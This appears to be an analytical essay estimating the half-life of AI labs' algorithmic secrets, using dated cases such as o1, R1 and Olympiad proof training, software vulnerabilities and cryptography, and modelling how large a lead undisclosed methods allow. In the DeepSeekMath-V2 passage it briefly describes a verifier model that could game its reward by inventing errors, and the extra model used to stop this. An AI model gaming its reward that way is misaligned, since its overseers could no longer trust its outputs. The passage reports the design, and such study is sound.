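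A short gap between two releases also doesn't show whether the second developer copied or rediscovered the first one's methods. Zhipu's GLM-5 came out within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Fast Company Middle East presents this as a sign that leads are shrinking, but says that nothing suggests GLM-5 borrowed from Opus. A week is too short to rediscover a method, or to distill a model and train a large successor, so Zhipu must have done most of the work before Opus 4.6 was public. We therefore can't use GLM-5's release date to infer how long any of Anthropic's secrets lasted.

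A published recipe that other teams can run is much better evidence, and R1 has one. Steady progress by a lab that doesn't distill its rivals' models is also better evidence, and ByteDance may be such a lab. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distillation and accepted slower progress as a result. If the ban held, ByteDance passed R1's AIME score within months without copying an American model, which makes it hard to believe that distillation explains everything Chinese labs have achieved.

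Many labs probably do both. A lab that uses Claude to grade answers must have built a reinforcement learning system to use the grades, so it may know the method well and still depend on a rival's model to apply it. The date when such a lab's score catches up is very weak evidence of when it learned the method, since it could have done so months earlier or may not have done so yet.

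## Estimating the half-life of an algorithmic secret

The half-life, the time it takes for half of a set of secrets to stop being exclusive, is a convenient summary of how long secrets last. Estimating it requires cases in which someone outside the lab demonstrably had the method, and some allowance for the secrets that no outsider knows about.

### Adding up the routes

The term comes from radioactivity. Nobody can tell when a particular atom will decay, but if every atom has the same chance of decaying each second, half of any large sample goes in the same time. Suppose that secrets behave in the same way and end at a constant rate of h a month, however old they are. The share still exclusive after t months is then e^(−ht), which falls to one half when

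half-life = 0.693 ÷ h

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

A secret can end by several routes, and whichever comes first ends it, so the rates add up:

h = (number of rivals × each rival's rate of rediscovery) + leakage + theft

In a hypothetical case, five rivals each rediscover methods at a rate of 2% a month, leakage adds 3%, and theft adds nothing. The total rate is 5 × 2% + 3% = 13% a month, so the half-life is 0.693 ÷ 0.13, or about 5.3 months.

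Individual secrets would vary widely around that figure. One in ten would last less than 25 days, and one in ten more than 17 months. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the range of weeks to years that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, so the range doesn't prove that some methods are harder to keep secret than others.

The formula also suggests that security is most useful when rivals are unlikely to find the method on their own. If the lab in the example stopped every leak, the secret's half-life would rise only from 5.3 to 6.9 months, because the five rivals would still be searching. If the rivals didn't know the method existed, and each found it at a rate of only 0.2% a month, stopping the same 3% leakage would raise the half-life from about 17 months to 69.

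Real rates change over time and are not independent. A product launch, or a leak that reveals only that something works, can prompt all five rivals to start searching. A single half-life averages over these busy periods and the quiet months when almost nobody is looking.

### One rival, most rivals or everyone

The half-life also depends on who must have the method before it no longer counts as secret. In the example, without leaks, the half-life is 6.9 months if one of the five rivals is enough. If a majority is required, it is nearly 35 months, the time it takes each rival to reach an even chance of finding the method at 2% a month. At that point, there is also an even chance that at least three of the five have it. If leaks continue at 3% a month and each one reaches all five rivals, the half-life for a majority falls to about 17.5 months, which is still more than three times the half-life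 for the first rival at the same leak rate.

The public may have to wait even longer than rivals to learn a method, because a rival that works it out has the same reasons to hide it as the inventor had. This extra delay can be long. OpenAI described its large language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but didn't release the model. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months, while an open model as good as GPT-3 took 23 months to appear, from Meta. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders couldn't have known that it was better than GPT-3.

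Those delays followed a published paper, so they reflect the engineering and money needed to copy a method more than the effect of secrecy. A method that its owner never described should take longer to copy, other things being equal.

For a lab that wants to stay ahead, the most important date is when the first capable rival gets the method, while for academics and small companies it is when the method becomes public. The estimates below use the first date on which somebody outside the lab demonstrably had the method or an equivalent. That date can be later than when the first rival actually got the method, and often is if the rival keeps it secret.

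### The Olympiad methods of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each and requires full written proofs. The training that produced o1 and R1 doesn't carry over easily to proofs, because a program can check a final number but can't easily check a written argument. A lab that wanted to do well at the IMO had to find a way to reward work that is hard to verify.

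OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points, enough for gold. In the announcement, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". Test-time compute scaling means using more computing while the model works on a problem. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that three people did the work in two months, using reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. That puts the start of the project in about May 2025, although the team surely drew on older OpenAI methods.

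Willison also recorded that Google DeepMind announced its own gold-level result two days later, graded by the IMO's coordinators. Noam Brown of OpenAI's team thought Google's approach was a bit different from OpenAI's. If the two methods were close enough to count as one, OpenAI was never the only lab to have it; otherwise, each lab had a separate secret that achieved the same result.

Huang and Yang (2025) reached gold level without knowing either lab's training method. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they had publicly available models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, write, check and repair proofs in a loop. This matched the labs' gold-level result but didn't show how to train a model to write better proofs.

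DeepSeek published a training method in November 2025. The model that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe also solved five of the six problems. They trained it in four steps:

1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's errors and predicts the score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematician's.
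2. The verifier could earn that reward by guessing the right score and inventing errors to justify it. DeepSeek trained another model to judge whether the errors were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgement.
3. A third model, the generator, learned to write proofs and then assess them. Its reward was 0.76 × the verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × a score for the accuracy of the self-assessment.
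4. As the generator improved, the verifier checked its new proofs many times over, and the results became fresh training data. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring altogether.

The weights in step 3 reward honest self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0, a generator that says so and correctly identifies the flaws earns 0.24, while one that calls the proof perfect earns 0. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

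During testing, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Neither OpenAI nor Google has described its training in comparable detail, so it is unknown whether they did anything similar. But DeepSeek had a method that solved the same training problem, and everyone who read the paper has had that method since that month.

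A complete public version did not appear until September 2026, when Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) released two trained models from the chip company NVIDIA, with their training data and code, in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their system had scored 30 points at that summer's Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. Their reinforcement learning used DeepSeek's reward design, without the part for self-assessment, and ByteDance's technique of skipping problems on which every attempt earns the same score. They also trained one of the models on proofs written by a later DeepSeek model, so their method was partly distillation. The Olympiad methods therefore became public either four or fourteen months after OpenAI's announcement, depending on whether a paper is enough or a complete release is needed.

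### Six dated cases

The table includes five other cases with usable dates. One is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs that a computer can check. DeepMind announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a companion system had reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and explained the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

| Method | Existed by | Announced or released | First known outsider | Months from invention | Months from announcement |
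|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1's reasoning training | About summer 2023 | September 2024 | DeepSeek, November 2024 | 16 | 2.3 |
| R1-Zero's unpublished settings | About November 2024 | January 2025 | ByteDance, March 2025 | 4 | 1.8 |
| AlphaFold 2 | May 2020 | November 2020 | University of Washington, June 2021 | 13 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4's design | September 2022 | March 2023 | SemiAnalysis, July 2023 | 10 | 3.9 |
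| Olympiad proof training | About May 2025 | July 2025 | DeepSeek, November 2025 | 6 | 4.0 |
| AlphaProof | July 2024 | July 2024 | Readers of *Nature*, November 2025 | 16 | 16.0 |
| Total | | | | 65 | 34.5 |

Several entries need caveats. The date for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's statement, cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), that it spent six months on safety work and refinement before releasing the model. The GPT-4 secret ended with a leaked description rather than a working copy. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* says the university's system "largely recreated" AlphaFold 2's performance, which is generous given the ten-point gap between them. ByteDance matched DeepSeek's result with settings that may differ from DeepSeek's own. AlphaProof's owner disclosed the secret itself, and a rival may have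 discovered it earlier, since ByteDance also built a strong prover of this type in 2025.

If the rate of loss is constant, the best estimate of the half-life is

0.693 × (total months of exposure ÷ number of secrets ended)

Counting from invention gives 0.693 × 65 ÷ 6, or 7.5 months. Counting from announcement gives 0.693 × 34.5 ÷ 6, or 4.0 months.

Six cases are too few to estimate the half-life precisely. Even if every date were exact and the cases were a random sample, the true half-life could easily be half the estimate or well over twice as large. The 95% interval is 3.9 to 20 months from invention and 2.0 to 11 months from announcement, based on the standard calculation, which uses a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per ended secret, or twelve in total. AlphaProof accounts for nearly half of the exposure after announcement, and without it the estimate from announcement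 falls from 4.0 months to 2.6.

The table can also give separate rates for the periods before and after each announcement. The six methods existed for a combined 30.5 months before their owners announced anything, and no outsider can be shown to have had any of them in full during that time, although Patel had outlined GPT-4's design seven weeks before its announcement. All six secrets ended in the combined 34.5 months after the announcements, a rate of 17% a month.

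This is weaker evidence that announcements end secrets than it looks. With no losses in 30.5 months, the true rate of loss before announcement could still be as high as 10% a month, which would mean a half-life of about seven months. The comparison is also partly circular, because a method that a rival found and released first would be unlikely to appear in the table as the original owner's secret. The burst of rival reasoning models that followed o1's announcement is better evidence.

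### Secrets missing from the table

The table includes only methods that the public found out about. It omits secrets that labs still hold, which are the ones that have lasted longest. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Leaving out the survivors would make the disease look far deadlier than it is, so researchers count the months each survivor has lived but do not record a death for them.

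The same correction works here. If labs hold three more secrets, each 24 months old, these add 72 months of exposure and no endings. The half-life from invention becomes 0.693 × (65 + 72) ÷ 6, or 15.8 months, more than double the original estimate, with an interval of roughly 8 to 43 months. Each additional secret of this kind adds another 2.8 months, so ten in total would make the half-life about 35 months. The half-life measured from announcement doesn't change, because these secrets have no announcement date.

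Nobody outside the labs knows the right number to add. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that labs increasingly have internal systems well ahead of what the public can use, citing OpenAI's Olympiad model. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. If they are right, a growing share of methods will never have an announcement date.

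Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies don't have "that much secret sauce", because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. This is some evidence, but distillation can keep an open model close to a closed one without its developer learning any of the methods behind the closed model.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure directly how much developers' secret methods contribute to model performance. They compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, and estimated how well training compute, release date and developer each explained performance. Some developers clearly got more from the same compute than others, but at the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance.

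That result puts an upper limit on how much the leading labs' secrets were worth relative to one another, but it doesn't show how many secrets there were. If three labs each hold a different secret that doubles efficiency, their models will look equally efficient. The study also covers only released models, so it would miss a method used so far only in unreleased ones.

The table can also omit secrets that ended quickly, because a lab that works out a competitor's trick seldom announces it. If Anthropic copied o1's method in two weeks, as rumoured, the table's date for o1 is about two months late. Five labs might find the same data-cleaning rule in the same month, and no outsider would list it as a secret. These omissions make secrets look more durable than they are, but they change the estimate less than omitting long-kept secrets does. Adding three secrets that each ended silently after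 one month lowers the half-life, measured from invention, from 7.5 months to 5.2, whereas adding the three long-kept ones raised it to 15.8.

The table is also skewed toward famous methods. They won contests, topped benchmarks or belonged to the best-known model in the world, so an unusual number of capable people tried to copy them. If leakage is 3% a month and ten rivals each have a 4% monthly chance of finding a method, its half-life is 1.6 months. With the same leakage and two rivals at 1% each, it is almost 14 months. Most of a lab's methods are less glamorous, such as a good way to schedule experiments or to decide which web pages to discard, and are probably nearer the second case.

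Invention dates are vague because an idea becomes a method gradually. If OpenAI did not have a usable version of o1's training until March 2024, the secret's exposure was about eight months, not sixteen, and the overall half-life measured from invention drops to 6.6 months. DeepSeek also appears in three of the six rows, twice as the copier and once as the owner, so the table reflects one very capable company's habits as well as the field's.

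On this evidence, 4 months is a fair guess for the half-life of a famous method after its announcement. The 7.5 months measured from invention is best treated as a low estimate for secrets in general, because including a few forgotten, long-lived secrets would raise it substantially.

### Leaks between industrial firms

Secrets in industry generally seem to have a half-life close to the AI estimate from invention. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for a study published in 1985. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information on how the product or process worked within about a year. If those figures are average lifetimes and secrets are lost at a constant rate, the half-lives are 8 to 12 months for the decisions and about 8 months for the details.

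The agreement may be a coincidence. Mansfield's figures concern information reaching a rival, and a rival with good information may still be far from a working process, as the TEA laser showed.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to track how ideas move through the American economy, and found a much slower pace. The most common lag between one firm's scientific paper and another firm's citation of it was 3.3 years, and for technology it was 4.8 years. Those lags include the time it takes to do new work with an idea and publish it, so they are weak evidence of when the second firm first learned of the idea.

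### Software vulnerabilities

The best data on secret lifetimes come from computer security. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw for which no public fix exists. Governments and criminals who know of one can use it in attacks until someone else reports it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses a private list of more than 200 tools for exploiting such flaws, from 2002 to 2016. Over half of the flaws were still publicly unknown, so the RAND researchers could count the secrets that had survived, which isn't possible with the AI table.

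Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. If exploits were lost at a constant rate with the same average lifetime, those cutoffs would be 2.0 and 9.6 years, so a constant-rate model fits the long-lived exploits well but underestimates early losses. The model's half-life is 4.8 years, over seven times the estimate for AI secrets measured from invention.

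Independent rediscovery was rare. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year, or roughly 0.5% a month. That doesn't fit neatly with an average life of 6.9 years, which implies that about 13% of flaws expire each year. The mismatch arises partly because the measured rate depends strongly on the time window used to look for overlaps, as Ablon stressed when presenting the study.

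Discoveries also cluster. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) describes the case of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The flaw went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other, so the chance of discovery had not stayed constant.

AI tools seem to have raised the rediscovery rate. In an email discussion among open-source developers in spring 2026, Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within a few days, before developers could merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs had been reported more than once. Neither account is comparable with RAND's 5.7%, because both cover only flaws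 that somebody reported. But the developers had a plausible explanation for the duplicates: people who ask similar models similar questions get similar answers, so they find the same flaws.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Historians can now date both the secret discovery and the public rediscovery of two cryptographic ideas. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976, and a team at MIT found essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977. None of them knew about the British work, which GCHQ acknowledged only in 1997.

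GCHQ had the general idea to itself for about six years and the practical method for about four. Until 1997, anyone listing inventions in cryptography would have credited both to the Americans and missed GCHQ's earlier work. The public record of AI research may also omit discoveries that were kept secret.

IBM's secret lasted longer. In 1974 its researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis while designing the cipher that became the American government's Data Encryption Standard. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studying how the difference changes. The researchers strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about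 it.

The secret stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, even though the government had published the cipher itself in the 1970s. The cipher's design included a defence against the attack but did not reveal what the attack was. The NSA already knew the technique when IBM found it, so IBM never had sole possession of the secret.

### Why lifetimes differ so much

The number of people searching explains part of the range. Few academics worked on ciphers in 1974, while in 2024 dozens of well-funded teams were trying to make language models better at mathematics. Those teams also read the same papers, used much the same designs and tested their models on the same problems, so they were likely to find the same next step, just as people who use similar models to search for bugs report the same flaws.

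People also need a reason to look for a secret. The launch of o1 gave them one, but nobody publicized GCHQ's discovery or IBM's attack. Similarly, outsiders have no sign that a secret flaw in a program exists until someone uses it carelessly.

The chance of rediscovery also depends on how many different things there are to find. A large program can contain so many flaws that two searchers may each find dozens without finding the same one, which helps to explain RAND's low rediscovery rate. A way to reward long chains of thought is easier to rediscover, because a few simple schemes work and any team that experiments enough will try them. Many smaller AI methods are more like software flaws. There are countless ways to filter training text, and a rival who never finds a particular lab's filter may find another that is just as good. The first lab's secret then stays exclusive but gives it little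 advantage, so a long half-life for such methods would overstate how long they keep their owner ahead.

Finally, leakage and theft vary with the organisation. GCHQ and the NSA could bind their staff to secrecy for life under threat of prosecution, and few of their cryptographers could have taken the same work to a competitor. A researcher in San Francisco can join a rival lab immediately. If such moves and conversations leaked just 3% of a lab's remaining secrets each month, half would be gone in 23 months, even if rivals rediscovered none of them.

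## How large a lead undisclosed methods can hide

A lab's exclusive advantage depends on how fast it finds new methods and how long it keeps them to itself. Suppose a lab finds one useful method a month, and these methods together triple its efficiency each year. Each must then add about 9.6%, because twelve gains of that size multiply to 3. If secrets have a half-life of six months, the average method stays exclusive for 6 ÷ ln 2, or about 8.7 months. At any time the lab therefore has about 8.7 methods that nobody else has, which together make it about 2.2 times (1.096^8.7) as efficient as it would be without them.

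The same calculation works for any number of methods, as long as the yearly gain is the same:

exclusive advantage = g^(half-life ÷ 0.693)

Here g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and the half-life is in years.

| Half-life | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2× | 3.6× | 5.3× |
| 12 months | 4.9× | 13× | 28× |
| 24 months | 24× | 176× | about 770× |

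Doubling the half-life squares the advantage, so a modest error in the half-life becomes a large error in the advantage. With threefold annual progress, the half-life of 7.5 months estimated from six dated cases gives a 2.7-fold advantage. Adding three long-kept secrets raises the half-life to 15.8 months and the advantage to eightfold.

A large advantage also takes years to build. One half-life after a lab starts keeping secrets, its advantage is only the square root of the final figure. With a half-life of 24 months and threefold annual progress, the advantage is 4.9 after two years and about 11 after four. The leading labs stopped publishing their main advances only in the early 2020s, so they have had little time to reach the figures in the bottom row.

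### Why the real advantage is probably smaller

The formula assumes that every gain begins as one lab's secret. But labs take many improvements from published papers, and rivals often discover the same method at the same time, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have done with their Olympiad models. If rivals have half of a lab's new methods from the start, the advantage again falls to its square root, so the 2.2 in the table becomes 1.5 and the 176 becomes 13.

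Rivals also have secrets, which reduce a lab's lead over them. If one lab improves sixfold a year and another threefold, and both labs' secrets have a six-month half-life, their exclusive advantages are 3.6-fold and 2.2-fold. The faster lab is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the slower one. Two labs that each had a 24-fold exclusive advantage would appear equally efficient.

The formula treats gains as independent, but two data filters may remove many of the same bad pages, so the second adds less than it would alone. The formula also gives every method the same expected lifetime, although the most valuable methods probably attract the most imitators.

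For these reasons, the table is best read as an upper bound, except that the lead over a slow rival could exceed its figures. A secret stops being exclusive once the first outsider has it, but other rivals may take much longer to get it. A comparison between the leader and one particular rival should therefore measure each method's lifetime by how long that rival takes to get it.

### How fast methods improve

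The yearly factor g is almost as uncertain as the half-life. Epoch AI found published estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300. It blames this wide range mainly on a shortage of good data, made worse by doubtful statistical assumptions.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, counts only changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 as algorithmic progress, and leaves out the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to model size. It gives a rough guess that these changes add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. The essay attributes other gains to better data, distillation and engineering for particular chips. It also suggests that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year counts some gains twice. If a lab buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often, and then fixes the problem, the fix can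 look like a better algorithm when the lab has only gained the use of its new chips.

The essay offers a useful check, though its writer admits to having no experience of training language models. The recent program nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, for $73 instead of about $43,000. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

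At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models released between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think used enormous compute to make up for poor methods. Inefficient models are easy to improve on, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how fast the most efficient lab is improving.

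With a six-month half-life, a yearly factor of 1.3 gives an exclusive advantage of 1.2, while a factor of 60 gives 19. Neither factor is the right input. The factor of 1.3 omits work on data, which labs keep secret and which Epoch AI thinks accounts for most of the progress, and the factor of 60 includes distillation, which requires a better model to copy from.

Even the middle estimates may include gains from public methods. In the experiments that Epoch AI reviews, a modern transformer was more than 20,000 times as efficient as the older LSTM design when the results were extrapolated to a training run of 10²³ operations. Most of that gain came from two public advances, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The gain from these methods grows with model size, and observational studies can count that growth as new algorithmic progress.

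Threefold to sixfold therefore seems a reasonable range for the formula, but it could already be out of date. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Gains on capability tests did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree on why.

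### A search for secret methods in test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, based their comparison of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fitted this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

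Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures how much better or worse one developer does than others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side. A developer whose term is d therefore performs as if it had 10^(d ÷ 0.79) times its actual compute, relative to small developers. DeepSeek's term is 0.28, which gives a factor of 2.3. Microsoft's factor is about 60, but that may reflect distillation more than secret methods, because its models in this period included the small Phi series, which was trained largely on AI-written text.

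Company effects explained 14 to 18% of the variation in scores, and shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. To study the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first year, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last period.

| Source of the improvement | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
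| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between the companies | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

The difference between companies is equivalent to having a little over twice the compute, while compute grew about 5,000-fold. This comparison is the basis for the paper's conclusion that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance.

An uncertain compute estimate and the choice of starting point make the result less decisive. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI gives a speculative 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a later and very compute-heavy model. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute contributed about 2.1 instead of 2.9. GPT-4 was already on sale during that first year, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.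 Measured from GPT-4, frontier compute grew about 190-fold rather than 5,000-fold. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, compute was still the main source of improvement at the frontier, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than the percentage.

The study's developer term for OpenAI implies a factor of about 10, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 550. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to distinguish an OpenAI with no secret methods from one with an enormous advantage.

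The developer term is also fixed for the whole two and a half years, so it captures only lasting differences. If a company had a powerful method to itself for seven months, much of the benefit would end up in the remainder, which explains 32 to 47% of the variation. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may include company innovations that change over time, which are the kind of secrets a short half-life would produce.

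### Kaplan's opposite conclusion

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier.

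Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A later model just below 10²⁶ would have used about three times as much compute. If Anthropic had increased its training compute fivefold a year, a model in November 2026 would have used about 17 times as much. Over the same period, the best score of a released Claude model on Anthropic's capability index rose from 140.5 to 179.4. Anthropic didn't specify which models fell below 10²⁶, so its strongest one may have used more.

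Much of the disagreement with Mertens and colleagues comes from the period their data cover. The data end in March 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, which is the point where compute looks most important. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

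The results also depend on the choice of models and tests. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while thinking. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Anthropic's index gives more weight to what reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predict text equally well but score 130, 133 and 140.5 on it.

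Finally, Kaplan's compute figure covers the training of one model, not the experiments that produced the method. A lab might use vast compute to test training recipes and write synthetic data, and the resulting gain would look like a better algorithm. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic also has a reason to stress how little compute its models need, because it wants American laws on large developers to apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

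Even if Kaplan is right that methods drive nearly all progress, they might not give any lab a lead. He compares each Claude model with earlier ones, so a method that every lab found in the same month would still count fully toward that progress.

### How far apart the models are

Performance gaps between labs' models are indirect evidence of how much advantage secret methods give. If one lab had a huge advantage in methods, its models should be well ahead of those from competitors with similar resources.

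Epoch AI measures these gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent comparisons, mostly between closed models and open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese.

| Comparison with closed models | Reported | Open-weight models behind by |
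|---|---|---|
| Overall index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall index, since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI reports that the 2026 figure for the overall index is equivalent to 8 points. That gap is larger than it sounds because the frontier had sped up. The index rose by 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), and at that rate 8 points would have taken nearly six months.

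The choice of test can change the measured gap by several months. *How far behind are open models* used 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably give the more accurate estimate.

Other analysts report the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) describes an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. A percentage of a test score is hard to interpret because the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first.

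The leading American labs were even closer together in autumn 2026. In mid-September, GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch index with 166 points, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Within about a week, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at roughly the same level, and Hong (2026), in an Epoch AI article on how well the two models handle real work, named both as the top models on the index.

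As with GLM-5 and Opus 4.6, a week is too short for copying. The two labs' strengths also differ, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new set of professional tasks but still found it weak at software engineering. The labs may hold different secrets of similar total value, but different priorities in choosing training data would produce the same pattern.

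All these comparisons leave out models that labs haven't released. Kaplan's charts include three such models, which give outsiders a rare measurement of a hidden lead. An internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's index. Fable 5.2, still its strongest released model in November, scored 179.4. By then Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3. The company's released models had gained about 1.9 points a month since June, so this internal model was between three and four months ahead of Fable 5.2.

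OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, and that model's score on the index is unknown. The gap between Anthropic's unreleased model and its released ones therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI.

### Why a gap in capability is not a gap in methods

A weaker lab may have worse methods, less compute, or both, and it may also be using a rival's outputs to catch up. A rough calculation separates these influences:

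leader's advantage in methods = gap in effective compute × follower's gain from distillation ÷ leader's advantage in compute

Chinese models trail the frontier by seven months on average. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, that lag is equivalent to a 4.9-fold gap in effective compute (15^(7/12)). Epoch AI thinks that many Chinese labs have about a tenth of the compute of the leading American ones. It also thinks that distillation reduces the compute they need several-fold, which could mean fourfold.

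| Leader's advantage in compute | Follower's gain from distillation | Leader's advantage in methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | None | 0.5× (the follower's methods are twice as good) |
| 10× | 4× | 1.9× |
| 3× | None | 1.6× |
| 3× | 4× | 6.5× |

So the same seven-month gap is consistent with Chinese methods being twice as good as American ones or several times worse. The calculation also treats the factors as independent, although a lab with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods.

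Still, the gap helps rule out extreme answers. Suppose an American lab has ten times the compute and the 176-fold advantage that goes with sixfold progress and a 24-month half-life. Effective compute would grow about 30-fold a year, so a seven-month gap would be a factor of 7.3. For Chinese labs to be only that far behind, distillation would have to multiply their effective compute by about 240, far more than Epoch AI's estimate. In the same calculation, the 24-fold advantage that goes with threefold progress would require distillation to multiply it by about 49.

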